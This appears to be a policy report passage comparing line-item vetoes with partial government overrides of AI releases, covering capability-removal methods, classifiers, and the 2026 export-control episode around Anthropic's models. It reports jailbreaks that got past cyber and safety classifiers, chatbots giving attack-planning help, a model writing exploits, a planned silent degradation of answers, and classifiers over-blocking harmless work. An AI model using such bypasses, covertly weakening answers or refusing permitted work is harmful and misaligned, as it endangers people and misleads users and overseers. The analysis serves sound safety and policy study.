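When relief is worth 12, the item veto helps by removing the bad project. When it is worth 5, the legislature can't include the bad project even without an item veto, because the governor would veto the whole bill. The item veto then only removes the legislature's good project, and the total falls from 16 to 10.

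The best outcome in both cases is to fund relief and both good projects. An item veto prevents that deal in a single round of bargaining, because the governor would keep her own project and strike the legislature's. The parties might still cooperate if they bargain repeatedly and each expects to control the government in future, and Fox and Polborn show that the item veto can then increase spending. The parties have more reason to keep funding each other's projects if a breakdown in cooperation would leave them worse off under an item veto than under an ordinary veto.

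They propose solving this by letting the two sides take turns deleting items until one stops. If the governor strikes the legislature's good project, the legislature can strike the governor's, so neither has a reason to start. Fox and Polborn know of no government that uses exactly this procedure, but Colombia, Panama and Paraguay have something similar. There, what remains after a partial veto becomes law only if the legislature approves it in a separate vote.

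### How drafters respond

Legislators can also make a provision harder to strike. Fisher (1996), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, collected state examples of this just before the federal Act took effect.

The simplest way for a legislature to limit a selective veto is to merge many items into one. Texas once listed 18 appropriations for its attorney general's department, then replaced them with one sum of $83,160. The state's supreme court allowed this in 1911, and one justice wrote that it would be lawful even if the legislature had done it deliberately to limit the governor's veto. The same year, an Oklahoma court ruled that a governor could not veto parts of a $285,810 university appropriation, because the legislature had only "apportioned" the total among purposes.

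Other courts resisted. In 1917 an Illinois court let the governor strike some of the 44 purposes listed under one appropriation, because treating the total as the only item would nullify his veto power. In 1974 a New Mexico court told legislators not to defeat the veto through "subtle drafting". But governors may accept lump sums. A budget analyst in Kansas told Fisher that governors there did not object, because large sums let agencies move money around during the year.

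Drafters can also connect a provision to something the governor needs. According to Brown, Utah's legislature put several unpopular proposals into a bill with essential spending in 2008. The bill contained 14 policy changes, and opponents challenged it in court under the state's single-subject rule. In Virginia, a drafter could protect an item by making other provisions depend on it, because a court ruled in 1940 that a governor could strike only what "can be lifted bodily" from a bill without damaging the rest.

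Legislators can also move a provision somewhere the veto doesn't reach. When Michigan's governor threatened to veto a provision that waived college tuition for Native Americans, legislators put the money into another account and agreed by letter with the head of the agency that it would pay for the waivers, which left the governor no text to strike. Legislatures can also fund programmes through taxes or special funds instead of appropriations. In 1936, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that the governor couldn't strike part of a revenue bill because it wasn't an appropriation bill.

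Congress could avoid the federal veto even more easily, because it had created that veto by ordinary law. Brookings pointed out that a single sentence in a spending bill could exempt that bill from the 1996 Act.

Legislators might also add items they expect the governor to strike, so they can tell voters they tried and blame her for the veto. None of Fisher's examples shows this, and it would be hard to prove, because a legislator who did it would have good reason to claim he wanted the project.

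### Vetoes as leverage

A governor can use an item veto to bargain over something else. *The Item Veto* (Kousser and Phillips, 2012) quotes Parris Glendening, a former governor of Maryland, who told legislators seeking money for a local school that he would turn his "full attention" to the budget as soon as his bill on urban growth passed. It also quotes Bill Hauck, who denied that such deals happen and said governors "just line out things that they want to line out". Deals like Glendening's may leave no veto to record, because the legislator votes for the governor's bill and the school gets its money.

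Trading votes in advance can weaken the case that the veto saves money. The Los Angeles Times reported warnings from political scientists that governors and legislators might protect each other's favourite projects, which could increase spending.

In 2017, Minnesota Governor Mark Dayton, a Democrat, struck budget items he had no objection to. The Republican legislature had passed $650 million in tax cuts that he opposed, in a bill worded so that vetoing it would also cut off funding for the state's revenue department. Dayton let the tax cuts become law but struck the legislature's own funding, and said in a letter that he wanted its leaders to renegotiate parts of the budget.

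The legislature sued. A trial judge ruled against Dayton in July, finding that the vetoes effectively abolished the legislature and that he did not object to its funding. On 16 November the state supreme court upheld the vetoes by five votes to one. It held that the constitution gave Dayton the power to issue them, and that the legislature had enough other money to operate until its next session. The court declined to decide whether he had used the vetoes to coerce the legislature.

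Dayton won the case but got none of the tax changes he wanted. By the time he signed a bill restoring the legislature's funding in February 2018, taxpayers had paid $768,000 in legal fees. The case shows how one side's drafting can encourage the other to misuse its veto. It also shows that a court may find it easier to rule on whether an official has a power than on why he used it.

The comparable abuse in AI would be a regulator blocking a harmless translation feature until the developer agrees to an unrelated demand. Requiring the regulator to give reasons would help only if a court could reject reasons that were false or unrelated to the feature.

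### From governors to regulators

The estimated effects on spending and taxes are almost no help in predicting how much a partial override would reduce harm from AI. The findings about conflict and drafting are more useful, because they depend on incentives that regulators and developers could also have. A regulator that wants the same things as a developer will rarely reject a feature, however much power it has. A developer that expects a rejection has reason to redesign the release around the rule, as legislators do with bills.

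But an AI regulator and a developer would know less about each other than a governor and a legislature do. A governor who strikes $25 million for a stadium knows how much spending she has prevented, while an AI regulator would have to estimate the harm from a feature, often using the developer's own tests. In Brown's model, the legislature also knows exactly what the governor will accept. A developer who has to guess what the regulator will accept might submit a dangerous feature to see whether it passes, or remove a harmless one to avoid delay. Clear published standards would therefore make deterrence more likely to work.

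Regulators and developers would also deal with each other often. This could build trust, since a developer that hides a problem in one model will need approval for the next, but it would also give officials more chances to trade one decision for another. The cooperation in Fox and Polborn's model depends partly on the two parties taking turns in power. Developers and regulators never swap roles, so there is less reason to expect the same restraint from them.

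The largest difference is that a developer can refuse to release what remains after a partial veto, whereas most legislatures can't stop the rest of a bill from becoming law. This makes a developer more like Colombia's legislature, because the developer can decide that the reduced version isn't worth offering and sell the full model in other countries instead.

In the four-part example, a developer that withdrew the whole release after a partial rejection would leave the public with nothing, which is worse than the 20 units it would get if everything were approved. A threat to withdraw is more believable in a small market, where maintaining a separate version may cost more than it earns. A large market such as the United States or the European Union would be much harder to give up. So a partial override could give some governments much more power than others, even under identical laws.

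### Evidence that would settle it

For budgets, the best test would be to follow several states that gained or lost an item veto at different times and compare them with similar states whose veto rules didn't change. Researchers would need early drafts as well as final laws to see which projects legislators dropped and which they moved or merged. They would also have to account for single-subject rules and judge whether the deleted projects were worth their cost, because lower spending alone would not show that the results had improved.

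A test of selective vetoes for AI would compare the same models in places where regulators could reject features and places where they could only approve or block whole releases. The regulators would keep each developer's first submission, record what the developer changed after informal talks, and publish how long each decision took. Independent testers would test every version for the banned capability and for quality in permitted uses. The comparison should include models that developers withdrew or never submitted, since leaving them out would make the policy look more successful than it was.

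If harm fell while permitted uses lost little and few releases were withdrawn, that would be strong evidence for partial override. If developers instead merged their features or left the market, a regulator might report few rejections and still have made the public worse off.

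## Whether a capability can be separated from a model

A partial override is only useful if the developer can take out the rejected part and leave the rest working. A developer can disconnect a web browser from a model in minutes, and the model will write code as well as before. Removing the ability to find flaws in software is much harder, because the model also needs that ability to program well.

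The table lists seven methods, roughly from easiest to hardest. With tools, access tiers, classifiers and trained refusals, the developer leaves the capability in the model and restricts its use. With reduced training, filtered data and knowledge removal, the developer tries to produce a model that lacks the capability.

| Method | What the developer changes | Who can verify it | Can it be reversed? | What else it can damage |
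|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool | The software connected to the model | Any user or inspector | Yes, in minutes | Every other use of that tool |
| Access tiers | Who gets which safeguards | Auditors who can see customer records | Yes, though users keep what they have learned | Legitimate users who don't qualify |
| Classifiers | A filter around the model | Outside testers, by sending sample requests | Yes, quickly | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
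| Trained refusals | How the model responds | Outside testers, by sending sample requests | Yes, by retraining | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects |
| Reduced training | How much the model practises in a field | Mostly the developer | Yes, with more training | Related skills |
| Filtered training data | What the model learns from | Inspectors with access to the data | Only with further training | Permitted knowledge in the same documents |
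| Knowledge removal | The weights of a finished model | Testers, but only in part | Sometimes, by retraining | Neighbouring knowledge and skills |

Safeguards and knowledge removal can both fail. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO investigators obtained potentially useful attack-planning information from all four chatbots they tested.

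### Tools and access tiers

Tools are the part of an AI release most like an item in a budget. If an overseer forbids web browsing, an inspector can check compliance by asking the model to open a page. The order has to cover the right products, though, because removing the browser from the developer's app changes only that app. A business that uses the model through its programming interface can still connect it to its own browser.

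O'Brien and colleagues also list a broader limit, allowing a model to answer questions but not carry out tasks. This would prevent it from attacking a website by itself, but also from testing a program it had just repaired.

Access tiers can be quite specific. According to Anthropic's September 2026 release, *Made with Fable 5.1*, vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards while all its other safeguards stay in place. A separate programme gives security professionals some less powerful models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos-class models.

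Anthropic also sells narrower access through Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. The product doesn't give customers direct access to the model. An overseer worried about exploit writing might accept a product like this even if it rejected general access to the model.

OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. As with Mythos, this hurts legitimate users outside the group most. In September only US organisations could get Mythos 5.1, so a foreign hospital's security team had to defend itself with weaker tools.

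### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ mainly in the classifiers around Fable 5, are the clearest example of restricting a capability without changing the model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic describes a process with two stages:

1. A small detector, called a probe, reads the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a conversation. The probe screens all traffic.
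2. If the probe flags something suspicious, a separate language model examines the conversation. Its result and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks the request.

Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out mostly on its own, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

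Rerouting blocked requests to Opus 4.8 inconveniences users much less than refusing them would, since someone whose harmless question triggers a classifier still gets help from a capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers triggered consistently on cyber tasks, and rerouting those tasks to the older Opus 4.8 reduced Fable 5's cyber abilities to that model's level, not to zero. An overseer who only wanted to prevent the new release from making attacks easier could accept this, but one who objected to any help with exploits would have to order refusals instead of rerouting, or restrict Opus 4.8 as well.

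The capability is still in the weights. In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, to write exploits for known flaws in an earlier version of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences missing. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, so only its safeguards keep this capability from its users.

### Restrictions that users can't see

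Fable 5 originally had a different kind of safeguard to keep it from helping other developers build frontier models. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's plan to make the model less effective at that work without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

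Anthropic replaced the safeguard within two days of the launch. Requests about frontier AI development now go to an Opus model, as other blocked requests do.

Silent restrictions would be a poor way to carry out a partial override. When a model visibly switches to Opus 4.8, customers can count the switches and complain about mistaken ones. If the model just gives a worse answer, an outsider can't easily tell a restriction from an ordinary error, and a regulator would have to rely on the developer's records. An order could require the developer to tell users whenever a restriction affects their request.

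### The safety margin

A classifier has to divide requests that range from clearly harmless, such as formatting a table, to clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits. Many requests between these extremes could be either.

Anthropic deliberately puts the line on the harmless side of this middle ground, so the classifier blocks some requests the company thinks are probably fine. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin. If the classifier makes a small mistake, or someone gets slightly past it, the request that gets through will most likely come from the margin and do no harm. However, the margin also blocks reasonable requests. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

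In June, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, which led to the export-control order. Anthropic then enlarged the restriction further and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, not all harmful cyber requests. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

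The company also conceded that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more. It said every other model it tested could reproduce the one exploit Fable 5 had demonstrated. If that is right, the restriction prevented little harm while inconveniencing ordinary programmers.

### Why repairing code overlaps with attacking it

Suppose a program stores a visitor's name in a space for 50 characters but never checks how long the name is. To fix this, a programmer has to notice the missing check, confirm that a longer name crashes the program, add the check and test the program again. An attacker has to take the same first two steps, but then tries to exploit the flaw instead of fixing it.

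A classifier that blocks all searches for flaws will also block much repair work, while one that blocks only explicit attacks will allow most repairs but also some preparation for attacks.

Anthropic changed its restrictions in September. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, the version of a program that people write and edit, but Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable versions that customers usually receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. This distinction only roughly separates defenders from attackers, because anyone can read open-source code, and some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary.

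Fable 5.1's safeguards also redirect requests to write exploits or to test a system by trying to break into it. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, should see around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Some of that reduction comes from allowing a task the company used to block, so it doesn't mean the classifier has become 60% more accurate.

The wording of a binding order on this subject would matter a great deal. If an overseer had banned "finding software vulnerabilities" in June, Anthropic would have needed permission to make the September change, whereas a ban on writing working exploits would have allowed it.

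### How a small error rate adds up

Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. One setting blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. A stricter setting blocks 99.9% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Result | Standard setting | Stricter setting |
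|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 990 | 999 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 49,950 |

With the standard setting, about 95% of the blocked requests are harmless. The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 29,970 more harmless ones, or 3,330 for each extra harmful request. This could be worthwhile if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but not if they concern minor pranks.

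Rerouting blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the loss from wrongful blocks. If the weaker model's answers are worth 80% as much as the stronger model's, rerouting 19,980 harmless requests loses as much value as leaving 3,996 unanswered. A better classifier would also reduce the loss. If it made 60% fewer wrongful blocks without missing any more harmful requests, the number of wrongful blocks would fall from 19,980 to 7,992.

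These figures don't show how many people made the requests. The 10 missed requests might come from 10 curious students or from one determined criminal, and an overseer would need to know which. The blocked harmless requests may also come mostly from a small group. With a 2% error rate across all users, the classifier could wrongly block security engineers every day without teachers ever noticing it.

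### Measured damage to permitted uses

Anthropic has published one fairly direct comparison of the same model with two sets of safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards on. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable 5.1's score, because Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks they intercepted.

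The gap is about 8% of Mythos 5.1's score, and Fable 5.1 still scored higher than Opus 5, which got 52.3%. If coding in the four-part example lost 8% of its value of 60, the spillover loss would be about 5, far below the break-even point of 30. Benchmark scores don't translate directly into value, but the comparison suggests that a developer can withhold exploit writing without ruining a model for most programmers.

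The 8% could overestimate spillover loss, since Anthropic may mean to block some of the intercepted tasks. Random variation between runs could also account for part of it. But for a security engineer, 8% is probably far too low an estimate. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

The losses were much larger in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including many everyday health questions, because useful and dangerous research can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

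Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People can now get more help from Fable 5 with symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. The company says the classifier still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could help or harm people. Showing that the changes did not reduce safety would require comparing how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after them.

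Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, which removes most of the reason for professional biologists to use the newer Fable 5. But Anthropic says that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. This illustrates the main benefit of partial override, which is that people in other fields could use the model while the developer worked on those safeguards.

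### Trained refusals

A developer can also train the model itself to decline harmful requests. Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1 behaved without its production classifiers across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It tested the model first without any standing instructions, then with the instructions used on Anthropic's consumer website.

| Test | Without instructions | With the website's instructions |
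|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmless response | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 0% | 0.34% |

The instructions reduced harmful responses from about one in 19 to one in 213, but added a few needless refusals. They are plain text, so the developer can easily adjust this part of the model's behaviour at any time. A business that uses the model through the programming interface doesn't automatically get the same instructions, so an overseer should test that version separately.

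Whether a response is harmful is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic graded the test strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but gave practical details meant to make it safer. A public-health agency might want the model to give those answers. An order to remove "help with illegal drugs" would have to specify whether it covered those answers.

Refusals do very little damage to permitted uses in this test. But retraining can have wider effects than intended, as in the insecure-code experiment that Mark and Scher cite. The developer should therefore test the model on unrelated subjects after changing what it refuses.

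### Making a model that lacks the capability

The remaining methods change what the model can do, and they become harder to apply once training has finished.

A developer can reduce training in a dangerous field, for instance by giving the model fewer security exercises. This may weaken specialist skills, but general skills can make up for much of the loss. Anthropic's Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them to do this. A model trained extensively to write and debug programs could likewise learn a lot about attacking them.

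Filtering the training data goes further by removing documents about the forbidden subject before training begins, so the model never learns from them. The filter faces the same problem as a classifier, because a paper on snake venom might help someone develop a poison or a drug. If the filter removes the paper, the model loses the knowledge for both purposes, and no access tier can restore it for vetted scientists. A developer could give those scientists the documents to use with the model, or train a second model on the full data, which would cost far more than changing a classifier.

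Filtering training data works best for narrow factual knowledge that few other tasks require, such as a particular production method. It is poorly suited to removing the ability to write exploits, because a developer who leaves out hacking manuals must still include programming to produce a useful coding model.

Timing also limits filtering, because an overseer who reviews a finished model can't order the developer to filter its training data without asking for a new model. If the release is already in use, this is closer to a full block followed by a replacement than to a partial override.

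Developers can try to solve this by removing knowledge from the finished model, which is often called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues mention fine-tuning and concept erasure, which aims to delete a concept from the model's internal workings. If this worked, the developer could keep the rest of the model without starting again. But related ideas share the same weights, so deleting knowledge of how a virus spreads could make the model worse at explaining how to stop it.

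Removing knowledge is also the hardest kind of removal to verify. If a model no longer answers a set of questions, that is some evidence that the knowledge is gone, but it may still be in the model without appearing in the answers to those questions. An inspector with access to the weights can investigate further, but no inspector can list all the knowledge in a model to confirm that a particular piece is missing.

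### Open weights

If a developer publishes the weights, most of these options are no longer available, because classifiers, access tiers, standing instructions and the switch to a weaker model all run on the developer's servers. Trained refusals do come with the weights, but they are cheap to remove. If Anthropic published Fable 5's weights, everyone who could afford to run them would in effect have Mythos 5.

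The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes many of its models and also runs an online service with filters. Under its December 2026 policy, it tests models without those filters. This is the right approach for open weights, because the filters protect only people who use DeepSeek's service. A test with the filters on could make a model look safe when the downloadable version is not.

Testing a model without filters still measures only the published version. People who download it can train it further, so an overseer should also find out how much of a missing capability they could restore and what that would cost. Reduced training, filtered data and knowledge removal matter much more for open models than for hosted ones, because the developer of an open model has to finish any restriction before publishing it.

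An overseer may be able to reject only the release of downloadable weights. The developer could then still offer the model through its own service, with classifiers and access tiers. This restriction is easy to verify and leaves most ordinary users unaffected, but it harms researchers who need to examine the weights and businesses that can't send confidential data to another company's servers. The developer could still publish the weights later.

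### What an overseer should measure

Before treating a capability as severable, an overseer would need several measurements, ideally from testers whom the developer doesn't control:

1. How much of the capability remains. Testers should try the version the public will get, the same model without its safeguards, and any weaker model that takes over blocked requests. They should also compare the results with existing tools. The GAO tests didn't measure how much the chatbots helped beyond an ordinary internet search, which was Anthropic's objection to them.

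2. How many harmful requests get through. The rate should cover the whole forbidden capability, not one known technique, and testers should report how hard they tried. One firm that Anthropic hired spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. As Jones and colleagues showed, combinations of models need a separate test.

3. How many harmless requests the safeguards block. The developer should report this by profession and type of task, because an average can hide severe losses for security engineers or biologists. It should also report what those users get instead.

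4. How well the permitted parts still work. The Terminal-Bench comparison is a good start, but testers should exclude tasks that the order is meant to block and repeat the test often enough to rule out chance. They can then compare the loss with the harm prevented.

5. How easily someone could restore the capability. The answer should cover ordinary users, customers with fine-tuning access and anyone who obtains the weights, with an estimate of the time, skill and money each would need.

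How strictly a capability must be blocked depends on how dangerous it is. If a mistake could cause thousands of deaths, an overseer might accept a large loss to permitted uses but let very few prohibited requests through. For a feature that mainly produces embarrassing pictures, the overseer should tolerate more misses and much less damage to the rest of the release.

An overseer would also have to repeat the measurements when the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Between June and September, Anthropic released a stronger model, allowed it to search source code for flaws and cut its interventions in biology. Test results for Fable 5 in June would therefore be a poor guide to what Fable 5.1 could do or which harmless requests it would block.

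## What governments have done to parts of AI releases

In 2026, governments began restricting AI models before anyone had agreed on how to make these measurements. The United States used export law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The European Union gained powers that could apply to a single feature of a model, and its legislators banned one function. China proposed an export ban on certain cyber capabilities. Most of these measures were partial as written, but the American order against Anthropic soon affected far more people than it named.

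### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order with plans for a voluntary review of advanced models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design two things.

One was a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework that let developers give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to select those partners. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September, for example, officials could start testing it on 2 August.

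The order gave officials no power to reject a model or a feature. It stated that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Axios' *Scoop* credits that limit to David Sacks, a Trump adviser who associated licensing with regulatory capture. Officials who objected to one capability could therefore only ask the developer to change it or try to influence who got the model first.

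The framework did not yet exist when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Anthropic says the US government still helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, along with the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations.

### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported its terms in an article reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic had to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo.

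The Commerce Department uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department has previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The order barred everyone except US citizens and permanent residents from using the models for any purpose, rather than restricting particular functions. A Canadian could not have asked Fable 5 to proofread a letter, even though an American could still have tried to get an exploit out of it. Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous, since some attackers are American and very few foreigners are attackers.

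### From some users to none

Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer that evening. Checking passports at login would not have been enough because, as Greenberg Traurig explains, many customers reach a model through other companies' software. When an employee of an American bank asks the bank's coding assistant a question, the assistant may pass it to Fable 5. Anthropic knows which bank sent the question but not who typed it, and that person might be a foreign national working in New York.

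Some observers think the government intended a total shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models, and used export controls because they wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone. An unnamed official gave this view some support, telling Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release and that the model needed to "remain locked down" for a time. A shutdown fits those aims better than a ban on foreigners. But one official's remarks to a reporter don't establish what Lutnick expected when he signed the letter.

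An order against part of an AI release stays limited to that part only if the developer can carry it out in the time allowed, whatever the government intended. For example, a developer that had 90 minutes to stop a model from writing exploits, and no classifier ready, would probably switch off the whole model.

According to Mondaq (2026), Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the order to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. This data may help the company follow the wording of a future nationality limit more closely, but users would have to give up some privacy.

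### Conflicting accounts of the danger

Officials' reasons for the order don't quite match. The unnamed official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

Sacks gave a similar account under his own name, but he said the jailbreak affected Fable. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the technique, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Which model he and the official meant matters because Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to get past, so a jailbreak of it would be little evidence of what a stranger could do with Fable.

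The two accounts also imply different remedies. If Fable 5's safeguards had a gap, Anthropic could fix it by improving a classifier. Officials had more reason to delay the whole release if the government needed time to secure its own computers.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary at the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, gave the fullest public account in July, in testimony to a House committee (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, not his bureau, makes such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the issue with the White House. He also said other departments had not reviewed the decision, because the law doesn't require such a review for an "is informed" letter.

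Anthropic's statement on 12 June described only minor findings. By 30 June, Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report with the government and added that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws. This was somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested, though the company said much weaker models could do the same.

At least one outside expert agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), he claims that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. He could not have known whether CAISI had found anything missing from Amazon's research.

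### Which part export law could reach

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have tried to control: the models' weights, their dangerous outputs, and all access to them. In this report's terms, these are roughly a component, a capability and a whole release.

Weights are the easiest part of a release to fit into export law, because they are the technology itself. But people who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

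It is harder to say whether US export rules cover a model's outputs. The rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify. An order based on this theory could have been a partial override, because Anthropic could have blocked such instructions for everyone, without checking users' nationality, and left the rest of the model available.

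Restricting all access is the hardest to justify. Export rules treat "releasing" technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, and earlier guidance does not count merely potential access as a release. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

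The rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though programmers can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. This weakens one reply the government could make, which is that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

Lutnick chose the widest control, although the legal basis was strongest for a narrow one. His letter named the two models but did not specify any outputs. He relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted all foreign nationals. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

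### How the restrictions ended

The government first widened access to Mythos 5. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use it, Gold reports in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

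This made access depend on a person's employer rather than their nationality. A French engineer at an approved power company could now use Mythos 5, but in practice an American at an unapproved one could not. It also meant the model with fewer safeguards returned first. Officials may have trusted a list of known organisations more than a classifier that millions of strangers could try to bypass.

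Fable 5 returned after Anthropic changed the release. The company trained a stricter cyber classifier while working with the government, CAISI researchers tested it, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of vetted partners |
| 12 June, as ordered | The public, except foreign nationals | Vetted partners, except foreign nationals |
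| 12 June, in practice | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, with a stricter cyber classifier | A set of approved US organisations |

The restriction therefore began as a limit on some users, became a shutdown for all users, and ended as a limit on one function for users of every nationality. In the four-part example, the public loses all 100 units of value in a shutdown but would lose only some of the 60 units from coding with the stricter classifier.

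The outcome resembled a partial override, but no published order required the classifier. Besides the classifier, the government got promises from Anthropic of earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, without identifying the change that persuaded him.

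If CAISI's researchers thought as highly of the old safeguards as Anthropic reports, it is hard to see why officials took the model away from everyone. CAISI may have reached this view only after the June order, or other officials may have disagreed.

An informal limit on users also continued after the formal one ended. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to give more of its American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

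Nobody had a shared standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it allows;
- how little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack;
- how easily other people could discover or obtain the technique.

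The draft is meant to guide developers, but an overseer could use the same scores to decide what to order. It might require a new filter after a jailbreak that exposes one minor function, and suspend the model after one that unlocks most kinds of cyberattack. Because companies are writing the standard, an overseer would have to check their scores independently.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

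On the day Lutnick approved Mythos 5's return, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6. From the start, officials restricted which customers could use it. About 20 had access at first, according to AsiaOne. The preview covered all three versions, from Sol, the most powerful, to Luna, the cheapest.

Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI said that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which might mean only that officials received a list of names. Press reports, including the Associated Press story in AsiaOne, describe customers whom the administration had approved, which would mean that officials could reject a name.

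OpenAI did not mention any function that officials wanted it to remove. Approved customers got the models with the safeguards OpenAI had chosen. Everyone else had no access, even if they only wanted to summarise documents with Luna. On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI started releasing Sol to the public with the administration's approval, according to Quartz (2026).

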